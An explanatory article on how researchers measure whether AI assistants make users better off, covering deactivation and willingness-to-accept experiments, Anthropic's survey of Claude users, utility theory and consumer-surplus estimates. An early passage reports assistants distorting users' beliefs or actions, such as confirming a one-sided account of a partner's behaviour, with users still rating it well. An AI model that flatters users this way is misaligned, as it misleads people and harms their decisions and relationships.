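# Measuring whether AI assistants improve their users' wellbeing

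## What it means to ask whether an assistant makes people better off

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write, code, look things up, plan and talk through their problems. The companies that run them have detailed data on how much people use them, but usage alone doesn't show whether people benefit. Researchers have two main kinds of experiment for measuring that. In a deactivation experiment, they pay some users to stop using a product for a set time and track how their lives change. In a valuation experiment, they find out how much they would have to pay people to give the product up. Researchers used both methods to study social media before applying them to assistants.

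### Why heavy use settles so little

People could spend the same amount of time with an assistant, return to it as often and rate it as highly whether or not it makes them better off. Suppose a woman who runs a small catering firm uses an assistant for two hours a day, returns to it a dozen times a day and often clicks the thumbs-up button. It may be drafting her quotes and allergen sheets, so that she gets home in time to eat with her children. Or the quotes may take ten minutes, and she may spend the rest of the time repeatedly asking whether her message to her sister sounded cold, with each answer calming her for half an hour.

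Engagement usually means how much a person uses a product. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, measured it over each person's first four weeks by days with at least one session, total sessions, messages sent and minutes spent. Because people leave apps open while they do something else, the researchers capped each session at 120 minutes. They then tested each measure against changes in life satisfaction, sleep and other outcomes. This separate test is necessary because usage counts alone don't show whether the user's life has changed.

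Asking people how engaged they feel is of limited help in judging whether an assistant makes them better off. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), an experiment with chatbots that imitate their own users, included a standard engagement questionnaire with the item "The time I spent using the chatbot just slipped away." Both someone absorbed in good work and someone who stayed up later than they meant to would agree with that.

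Ratings look more promising because a thumbs-up is a judgment of quality, but users make that judgment on the spot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined rated conversations for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a one-sided account of a partner's behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than the baseline. Where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgments or sent messages it drafted, approval fell below the baseline, and some users wrote that they regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well, so collecting ratings later doesn't always solve the problem. Severe cases were rare, roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations depending on the type, and people who click rating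 buttons aren't typical users. The finding shows that users can approve of conversations that don't benefit them, but not how often this happens.

### The same life without the assistant

We would like to know the difference between the caterer's life with the assistant and the same life without it. Y(1) is her wellbeing next month if she keeps the assistant, and Y(0) is her wellbeing that month if she doesn't. The effect of the assistant on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She will live only one version of that month, so nobody, including her, can observe both numbers.

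"Without it" also needs a definition. She might go back to a search engine, ring her sister, hire a part-time bookkeeper or open a rival chatbot, and each gives a different Y(0). The definition also needs to include how long she goes without the assistant, since a week is a different comparison from a year.

One way to find out whether AI makes people better off is to ask them. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% reported that AI's overall influence on their life was positive, and only about 4% reported a negative one. These answers deserve some weight, since people know things about their own lives that logs don't record. But each respondent had to compare their life with an imagined one without AI, and someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may not imagine that life accurately.

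Comparing users with non-users swaps one problem for another. Suppose lonelier people are more likely to take up an assistant. Without it, the users would have averaged 6.0 on a ten-point life satisfaction scale, against 6.8 for the non-users. Suppose also that the assistant really does help its users, by 0.3 points. A survey will then find users at 6.3 and non-users at 6.8:

observed gap (−0.5) = effect on users (+0.3) + gap that existed anyway (−0.8)

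The product helps its users, but the survey makes it look harmful. With different starting numbers, a harmful product could look helpful. The survey measures only the left-hand side of the equation, and surveying more people would not separate the two terms on the right.

Random assignment removes the second term. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gives up the assistant, the people who stop and the people who continue will start out about equally lonely, rich, busy and anxious, and about equal in ways nobody measured. Any gap that opens afterwards estimates the average effect, give or take chance. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used this method, randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to go without it for either fourteen days or one. The average effect can still differ from the effect on each user. If half the users gain 0.2 points and half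 lose 0.2, the average effect is zero.

### What to put in place of Y

Researchers could measure several outcomes, and an assistant could easily improve some while worsening others. Most of these outcomes are forms of subjective wellbeing, meaning people's own reports of how they feel and how their lives are going.

Momentary mood is how a person feels when asked. A typical question, sent to a person's phone at random times of day, is "How happy do you feel right now?", answered from 0 to 10. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their life. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues introduced in 1985, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life." *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for their users' wellbeing, recommends this scale among others.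 It also recommends following up with users days or weeks after a conversation instead of measuring their satisfaction with a single session.

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, so a person who lives with others can still be lonely. A common item is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Measures of psychological needs come from self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel they act by their own choice (autonomy), can do things well (competence) and are close to others (relatedness). One item for competence is "I feel capable at what I do." After a year with her assistant, the caterer might score higher on competence but lower on relatedness, because she no longer rings her sister. Whether she is better off would then depend on how one weighs the two.

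These scales have different ranges, so researchers often convert results into standard deviation (SD) units by dividing an effect by the spread of the outcome among participants. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a treatment raises them by 0.12, the effect is 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The same 0.12-point gain would be a larger effect in SD units in a study whose participants had more similar scores.

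Economists tend to ask about money instead, which measures what people would choose rather than how they feel. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. A survey question might be "Would you stop using ChatGPT for one month in return for $30?" Someone who refuses $30 but accepts $40 has a WTA between the two. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something they lack. A question for measuring it might be "If you had no access to ChatGPT, would you pay $30 for a month of it?"

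### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, shows what researchers can and cannot learn without random assignment. Its main finding is that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account of Anthropic's report by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Respondents rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and Anthropic matched their answers to records of how they had used Claude. In March, 70% said their lives were going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public, according to the World Values Survey.

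On Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product, amount of use was almost unrelated to all four scores, whether measured by minutes, active days, number of conversations or time since joining. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, but those groups were small. If the top 1% means 1% of the respondents, it is about 22 people, and their average score is uncertain by roughly 0.4 SD in either direction, so a sizeable harm could go undetected.

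Wellbeing did correlate with what Anthropic calls intentionality, which is whether people use AI on purpose and feel able to control how much they use it. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents described their use as a deliberate choice and 76% felt in control of it, though 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit. Intentionality correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. A correlation of 0.36 means that people one standard deviation higher on intentionality averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher on self-knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 13% for intentionality and self-knowledge and 3% for intentionality and life satisfaction.

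Some of this may come from the questionnaire itself. People who rate themselves highly on one question tend to do so on others, and when Anthropic adjusted for that habit, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened while the other two held up fairly well. Some questions also overlap in content. A respondent who agrees that they use AI by considered choice will probably agree that they rely on their own judgment when making decisions, which was one of the self-knowledge questions.

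Self-rated capability was the only one of the four scores that changed significantly between March and September. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among respondents aged 18 to 24. The largest drop was on the question about building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. Nobody tested respondents' actual skills, and it is hard to know what they were rating. Those who reported that a skill had declined did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. 虎嗅网 reports Anthropic's suggestion that they had begun to count the AI's abilities as their own.

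Anthropic wrote its own questions, and the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem told Al Jazeera that it could easily have used established measures, as Faisal reports. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese account, puts the questions' internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, the degree to which items meant to measure one thing move together) at 0.60 to 0.69, a little under the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Noise at that level shrinks correlations by only about a fifth, so it can't have erased a strong link with usage. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson found the results in line with his own observations but pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

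Other surveys link AI use to worse wellbeing. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study from January in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots and found that those who used them more intensively at the start kept doing so, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing later. These studies covered different products and people from Anthropic's, so the results need not contradict each other. But none of these researchers randomly assigned who would use what, and all of their findings are open to the same three rival explanations.

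The first is reverse causation, where wellbeing shapes use. Anthropic itself suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open an assistant by reflex when they could have asked a friend. The correlation between intentionality and relationships would then be real, but teaching people to use AI more deliberately would not improve their friendships. Reverse causation could also explain the flat result for amount of use. If people turn to Claude more in bad months and it helps them somewhat, the two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation of zero.

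A common cause affects both of the things being compared, and age is an obvious candidate. Average intentionality rose from 3.54 among 18-to-24-year-olds to 4.50 among those 65 and over, and 凤凰网 reports that the youngest group also scored lowest on all four wellbeing measures. Older people might be both more deliberate and more content for reasons unrelated to AI. Income could similarly explain why heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, since people who earn more may use it more and be happier anyway. Statisticians can adjust for age and income, but not for things no one recorded, such as temperament or having a good boss. The fall in capability might be due to the time of year, since many young people start a course or a job in September and feel like beginners again. There was no comparison group of people who don't use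 Claude, which would have helped to check this.

Only 28% of the March respondents came back, which could also bias the results. Capability fell by an average of 0.09 points among the 624 who returned, but the average across the original 2,192 would not have changed if the other 1,568 had gained about 0.04 points each. That could happen if people who were thriving in demanding new jobs had no time for the survey. The March sample was itself selective. 凤凰网 describes it as active, paying users, so it would have excluded anyone who cancelled in February because Claude was taking up their evenings. The remaining heavy users would be those whom heavy use suited, so heavy use would look harmless even if it wasn't.

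Random assignment rules out reverse causation and common causes, because chance decides who keeps the assistant. It does not prevent people from leaving before the last survey, which can bias the results if one arm loses more participants than the other.

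## Experienced utility and decision utility

A wellbeing survey and a price can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a product benefits its users, even when both experiments are well run. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that Facebook users felt slightly better after four weeks without it, although they had wanted a good deal of money to stop using it. Economists could call either result a measurement of "utility", because the word has two meanings.

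Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and researchers infer it from what the person chooses. WTA measures decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Economists later dropped Bentham's meaning because they thought nobody could measure feelings and nobody needed to, since a rational person who wants to feel good will choose whatever feels best.

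Kahneman and colleagues answer the second point with an imaginary patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he chooses between the toasters as if they were equally good, although breakfast is much worse with one of them.

### How moments add up to a total

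The basic measurement is instant utility, which is how good or bad the present moment feels. Predicted utility is how much a person expects to enjoy an experience, such as an evening out, and remembered utility is their overall impression of it afterwards. Both can differ from what the person would have reported during the evening.

Total utility is what the moments add up to. Kahneman and colleagues derived a formula for it from three main assumptions. Adding a stretch of time that feels neutral leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole. They proved that anyone who accepts these assumptions must rank experiences by

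total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, where 0 means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The function v rescales the ratings so that they can be added, because the step from 4 to 5 may matter more than the step from 1 to 2. If every step matters equally, v is unnecessary, and the total is each rating multiplied by how long it lasted, summed over the whole period.

Suppose Tom spends one Friday evening inventing a detective story with an assistant and the next Friday cooking with his flatmate. He rates how he feels every half hour, from −5 to 5.

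| Evening | 7.00 | 7.30 | 8.00 | 8.30 | Total | Average of best and last rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective story | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cooking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Each rating covers half an hour, so the total for the story is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 2.5, and the total for the cooking is 0.5 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 5.5. On the third Friday, Tom remembers the twist at the end of the story and opens the assistant again, choosing the evening whose total was less than half the other's. The last column may explain his choice, since people tend to remember an episode by its most intense moment and its end.

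The formula gives an hour the same weight whenever it occurs, so a pleasant hour today counts the same as an equally pleasant one in ten years. It also relies on the ratings to capture how earlier activities affect later experiences. A hard walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the person's ratings during the walk have to reflect that.

Because nobody can rate every minute of a month, researchers use experience sampling, sending mood questions at random times and using the average answer to estimate the average for the whole month. In a trial where both arms cover the same month, comparing averages ranks the arms the same way as comparing totals, as long as every step on the scale counts equally. The neutral point, which is hard to locate on a scale from 0 to 10, then cancels out of the comparison.

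### The argument from choice to welfare

If the caterer turns down $40 to give up her assistant for a month, it is tempting to conclude that the month with it will be better for her than the month without it plus $40. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. She knows what her options are.
2. She correctly predicts how each one would affect her.
3. She chooses according to those predictions.
4. She cares only about what the researchers' measure captures.

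If all four hold, the option she picks will also score highest on the measure, but if any fails, it may not.

People are sometimes clearly mistaken about their options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They know that traffic comes from the right, and stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to walk in front of a car. Users of assistants seem likely to make less dramatic mistakes of this kind. The caterer may think she has to choose between using the assistant and typing every quote by hand, when the accounting software she already pays for can produce them.

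Predictions go wrong more often, and they tend to overstate how much a change in circumstances will affect people's wellbeing. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) collects the evidence. In one study, people who were not on kidney dialysis predicted that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients reported 0.56. Other researchers found that more precise scales made such gaps larger, which suggests that the two groups weren't just using the scale differently. The error also appears when the same people make a prediction and later report how they are doing. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who got a kidney had overestimated it, and those who didn't had underestimated it.

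Loewenstein and colleagues explain these results by projection bias. People understand which way their tastes and feelings will change but underestimate how far, so they expect to feel more as they do now than they really will. In its simplest form,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

An α of 0 means an accurate prediction, and an α of 1 means the person expects no change. Suppose an assistant is worth 10 points a week to a student during exams and will be worth 2 over the summer. With an α of 0.5, he expects it to be worth 6 over the summer, and he may pay for months when he barely uses it.

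Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found the same pattern with hunger, in an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. They had office workers choose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Some workers chose while hungry and others while full.

| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Will be hungry | Will be full |
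|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The choices of workers whose hunger would be the same when choosing and at delivery roughly show what people want when hungry (78%) and when full (26%). Among workers who had just eaten but would be hungry at delivery, choices moved only 58% of the way from 26% to 78%. Among those who were hungry but would be full, choices moved 69% of the way from 78% to 26%. These adults had decades of experience of being hungry in the late afternoon, so people may do no better at predicting life without a product they have used every day for two years.

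A user who states her willingness to accept (WTA) has to predict a month without her assistant while she is still used to having it. If she underestimates how well she will adapt, she will ask for too much. She may ask for too little if she answers during a quiet week and forgets how much she relies on the assistant in a busy one. People can also mispredict how a short session will affect them. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but it made them feel worse.

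Even people with the information to predict correctly may not use it when they choose. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

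For 21 of the participants, pain fell noticeably during those last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. If their pain fell steadily, it averaged 6.45 over the extra 30 seconds, which added about 194 point-seconds of pain to an otherwise identical trial. Most participants could correctly say how long each trial had lasted. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always preferred the short one. The cold-water participants seem to have skipped that comparison and chosen the trial they remembered as less unpleasant.

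According to the peak-end rule, remembered utility is close to the average of how a person felt at the most intense moment and at the end, and duration makes almost no difference. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with how bad patients later rated the whole experience. The average of peak and final discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with those later ratings.

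These episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A month of using an assistant differs in all three respects, so the rule may not apply exactly. The experiments still give a reason to distrust people's overall impressions of a product, including the impressions that lead them to keep it.

### When people choose to be less happy

The remaining premise is that people care only about what the measure captures. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this by comparing what people expected to make them happier with what they would choose. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults from a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 Cornell students. The surveys used thirteen scenarios in total, each with two options. In one, respondents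 could take a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, or one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6 hours of sleep.

Most respondents said which option would make them happier, or more satisfied with life, and also which one they would choose. Others answered only one question, so that the researchers could check whether answering both affected the responses. Answering both made the average gap between the happiness and choice answers somewhat larger, but the gap remained when different people answered each question.

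Among those who answered both, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements mostly ran in one direction, as the results for the Cornell students show. (The percentages leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.)

| First option / second option | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second |
|---|---|---|
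| Higher pay / more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college / more sociable college | 22% | 3% |
| Practical career / following a passion | 35% | 3% |
| Orange / apple | 3% | 2% |

If people had simply been careless, the disagreements should have split about evenly, as they did for the fruit. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a comparison because they expected little besides enjoyment to matter there.

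The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. Among students with the same expected happiness, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status best explained their choices. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor. A one-point increase in it, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point shift on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.08 each for control and family happiness.

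Only 7% of the students thought any disagreements between their answers were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Some may have been admitting to weak self-control. Across the surveys that included the question, respondents expected to choose differently from how they would want themselves to choose in 28% of cases. Excluding those cases did not change the main results.

Nobody in the study took a job, so the survey compared hypothetical choices with predicted happiness. People may also like to think of themselves as more devoted to purpose than they are. But the survey does show that people can choose an option they expect to make them less happy, so a low mood score alone doesn't prove that someone made a mistake.

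The wording of the wellbeing question also mattered. In Denver, people's choices differed from the ones expected life satisfaction would predict 11% of the time, compared with 17% for either of two questions about happiness. A trial that asks about life satisfaction as well as mood will therefore probably capture more of what people base their choices on.

It will still miss some of what people care about. When students explained their disagreements, many mentioned the happiness of family and friends, or goals such as long-term career success. Someone who uses an assistant to understand a frightening diagnosis may feel worse afterwards but still be glad she knows. If the caterer's assistant helps her write the letter that gets her mother a place in a care home, much of the benefit goes to her mother, who isn't in the trial. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the general point in 1974 by imagining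 a machine that guarantees happy experiences to anyone who plugs in. Anyone who would refuse to plug in cares about something besides how life feels.

### Which measure should count when they conflict

Consider Leila, who works in an office and studies for a degree in the evenings. Without an assistant to explain the material, she would have dropped out in her second year and spent her evenings with friends. With its help, she finishes. She rates her mood in the evenings at 5 out of 10 on average, and would have rated it 7 if she had left. Throughout, she turns down every reasonable offer of money to give up the assistant. Her mood ratings suggest that the assistant has harmed her, while her refusal of the money suggests that it has helped.

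One position is to rely on experienced utility. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing economic appraisal on it because people's forecasts of how they will feel are unreliable. People underestimate how well they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which is called the focusing illusion. An economist who takes this position would ignore what Leila would pay and add up how she felt hour by hour.

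Suppose she studies for three hours on 200 evenings, and her mood is 2 points lower while she studies. She loses 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 point-hours. If the degree gets her a job that raises her mood by 0.1 points across 16 waking hours a day, she gains 16 × 365 × 0.1 = 584 point-hours a year and makes up the loss in a little over two years. A one-month trial would record only the loss. A short mood survey can therefore be misleading even if experience is the right measure of wellbeing.

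But if the new job left her mood unchanged, an economist who counted only experience would have to conclude that the assistant had made her worse off. Her pride in the degree would count only as far as it raised her ratings. This conclusion seems wrong if she wanted the degree and knew what she would have to go through to get it. Kahneman and colleagues, however, limited their analysis to cases where someone has already judged that experience is the right thing to measure, and they accepted that freedom can be a good reason to leave people's choices alone.

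Bernheim and Rangel start from choices and remove the ones that rest on demonstrable mistakes. They count option x as better than option y if, in all the remaining situations, the person never chooses y when x is available. These situations can differ in ways that shouldn't affect the outcome, such as the timing of the choice or the wording of the options. If Leila would choose study over friends when planning her week on Sunday but friends over study on Wednesday night, neither option is better by this definition.

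A choice doesn't count if the person misunderstood her options, for example because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted the consequences. Researchers can look for evidence of this apart from her choices, for instance by testing what she knows. To call the choice a mistake, they also need to find that she chooses differently when she isn't confused. Suppose Leila believes that the assistant is teaching her the subject, then fails an exam that she has to sit without it. Her earlier refusals to give up the assistant become suspect, and the choice she makes after seeing her mark is the one that counts. If she had expected dull evenings and understood what she was learning, her earlier choice would still count, despite her mood ratings.

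*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives several possible reasons for deferring to people's choices: they may be a good guide to wellbeing, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or respecting them may matter for its own sake. But it is hard to decide how large a mistake must be to disqualify a choice. The evidence on projection bias suggests that most choices about lasting changes involve some forecasting error, so disqualifying every choice with such an error would leave few to learn from. If only gross errors disqualified a choice, a user who badly underestimated how well she would adapt might still count as having chosen correctly.

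It is also possible to treat mood, price and other outcomes as partial evidence. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that survey data like theirs could supply weights for combining happiness with other aspects of life in a single index. Their figures for the choice between a selective and a sociable college are the closest to Leila's situation. A one-point change shifted students' choices by 0.35 for their own happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.14 for family happiness. If Leila rates finishing the degree as one point worse for her happiness, two points better for purpose and one point better for her family, the sum is

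−0.35 + (2 × 0.17) + 0.14 = +0.13

The index slightly favours the degree, and so the assistant that got her through it. One point less for purpose would reverse this result, so it is no more certain than her ratings. The weights also come from hypothetical choices by students at one university, so the index can't be an independent check on choices. If those students overestimated how much a selective college would do for them, the index would repeat their error when applied to Leila.

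Allcott and colleagues left open whether survey measures or money should take priority in judging Facebook. For assistants, treating both as partial evidence seems the best of the three positions, provided that researchers also find out why they differ. A low mood score alongside a high price could mean that users predicted badly, or that they got something they wanted more than a pleasant evening. To help separate these explanations, researchers can record what users expect before the experiment and offer them the choice again afterwards. If Leila had expected to enjoy her evenings with the assistant, but asked for much less money after a month without it, her original price should count for little. If she had predicted the two-point drop and still turned down the money, her choice would be hard to call a mistake.

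## How valuation experiments put a price on access

Researchers get poor answers if they simply ask people how much money they would need to give up an assistant. Someone who thinks she is bargaining will name a high figure, and someone who expects no money has little reason to think about her answer. Economists have two standard ways to make an honest answer the best one for the person giving it. Either she states a price before seeing an offer, or she accepts or refuses a single offer at a price chosen at random.

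### Stating a price

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed the first procedure, which is named after them, in 1964. The participant states the smallest payment she would accept to give up the product, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, the experimenter pays her that amount and she gives up the product. If it is lower, she keeps the product and receives no payment.

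Suppose the caterer's true WTA for a month without her assistant is $50. This is how much better or worse off she would be than if she had simply kept it:

| Random offer | She states $30 | She states $50 | She states $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | −$10 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 | +$10 | +$10 | 0 |
| $80 | +$30 | +$30 | +$30 |

If she states $30, she may have to give up something worth $50 to her for $40. If she states $70, she misses an offer of $60 that she would have liked. Exaggerating can't raise her payment, because the random draw sets the payment and her figure only decides whether she takes it.

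If all offers from $0 to $100 are equally likely, her average gain from stating a price of s is

average gain = ∫ₛ¹⁰⁰ (r − 50)/100 dr = 12.50 − (s − 50)²/200

where r is the random offer. The gain is largest when s is 50. Being $20 out in either direction costs her $2 on average, but being $5 out costs only about 12 cents. The procedure rewards honesty without giving her much reason to work out an exact figure.

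An auction can have the same effect. In *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018), groups of students bid the amount they would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook. The lowest bidder had to deactivate and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody's own bid set their payment. For a week without Facebook, the 122 students asked for $38.83 on average, but the median was $15. One student bid $1,500, which added about $12 to the average.

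### Accepting or refusing one offer

In the other procedure, each person sees one sum and answers yes or no. The caterer can't influence the sum, so she does best to accept anything above $50 and refuse anything below it. This procedure is much easier to explain, but each answer reveals less. If she refuses $20, the researchers learn only that her WTA is higher than that, so they need to show different sums to many people and estimate what share would refuse each one.

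Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers applied this method to free digital products in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They wanted to measure benefits that gross domestic product (GDP) largely misses, since it counts what people spend and these products cost users nothing. They offered a representative sample of American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. They carried out the choices of one in every 200 respondents, selected at random, and paid those who had accepted after checking that they had stayed off.

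People still do best to answer honestly when only one answer in 200 counts, because their answer matters only if it is drawn. But an offer of $50 is then worth 25 cents on average, so people may not think about it for long. The median WTA was $48.49 in 2016 (margin of error about $32 to $72) and $37.76 in 2017 (about $27 to $52), so the fall could be due to chance. Asking people to state a price instead did not produce significantly different results.

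They also asked about whole categories of product, this time without paying anyone. The median respondent in 2017 wanted $17,530 to go a year without any search engine, compared with $322 for all social media. Someone who loses one search engine can switch to another, so the $17,530 doesn't measure the value of any particular one. Likewise, a user who would want $100 to give up every AI assistant might give up Claude for $5 if she could keep ChatGPT.

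### From yes-or-no answers to consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a month with an assistant is worth $60 to a subscriber who pays $20, her surplus is $40. Giving up the assistant would also save her the $20, so $40 is enough to compensate her. Nguyen therefore treats WTA as surplus, without subtracting the subscription price, in *What is generative AI worth?*, an online tracker at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. This assumes that respondents remember the saving when they answer.

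Researchers can find the average surplus without knowing anyone's exact WTA. Take three users who would give up their assistants for $5, $20 and $200. All three refuse any offer below $5, two refuse offers between $5 and $20, and only one refuses offers between $20 and $200. Multiplying each range by the share who refuse gives

(5 × 1) + (15 × 2/3) + (180 × 1/3) = 5 + 10 + 60 = $75

That is also the mean of the three amounts, and the area under the curve on a graph of the share of users who refuse each offer. The median user would take $20, and most of the mean comes from the one user who wants $200.

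### Two surveys of AI users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used single offers to price generative AI in the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 respondents from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. Participants had to have used generative AI at least once, and 15% of the 2026 sample had used it only once or twice.

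Respondents said whether they would accept a sum of money to go without every AI tool of this kind for a month, beginning the next morning. Each saw one of seven offers: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The offers were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to give up the tools and did not receive the money.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
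| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. (The paper's text rounds the 2026 median to $11.40 and in two places gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. If the surplus figures are even roughly right, users get far more value from assistants than they pay for.

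How often people used AI was the best predictor of their answers. The median amount regular users asked for was about $37 higher than for infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences. Using AI at work added about $9 and having a paid subscription about $3. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly, which isn't surprising because they were asked about losing all three. Frequent users may ask for more because they benefit more or because they have formed a habit.

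Nguyen's tracker puts the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the total had risen because there were more users.

### How much of the total depends on high valuations

With only seven offers, the researchers had to estimate what people would do at all the sums in between. They fitted a logit model, a standard curve for yes-or-no choices:

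share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))

Here a sets how willing people are to accept in general, and b sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Half of users accept when a + b ln p equals zero, so

median WTA = exp(−a/b)

The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

mean WTA = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (1 − share accepting p) dp

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the mean and median but not a and b. Setting a = −1.00 and b = 0.41 closely reproduces both 2026 figures. With those values, the mean breaks down as follows.

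| Part of the curve | Share refusing the highest sum in this range | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 44% | $11 |
| $20 to $100 | 29% | $28 |
| $100 to $500 | 18% | $86 |
| $500 to $1,000 (left out of the published mean) | 14% | $77 |

About 69% of the published mean comes from the part of the curve above $100, although fewer than a third of users would refuse $100. The $172 billion total depends little on the typical user's answer and heavily on the maximum the researchers chose. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $202 and the total to about $279 billion. With b below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the area under it grows without limit, so the model gives no finite mean unless someone chooses a maximum.

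Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their $500 limit as conservative because it treats anyone who would want more than $500 as wanting exactly that amount. They report that 12% of respondents refused the $500 offer, but their fitted curve predicts 17.5%. About 270 people saw that offer, so chance could move the 12% by around four points in either direction, which is not quite enough to explain the difference. The curve therefore seems to overestimate how many people have very high valuations, which inflates the mean.

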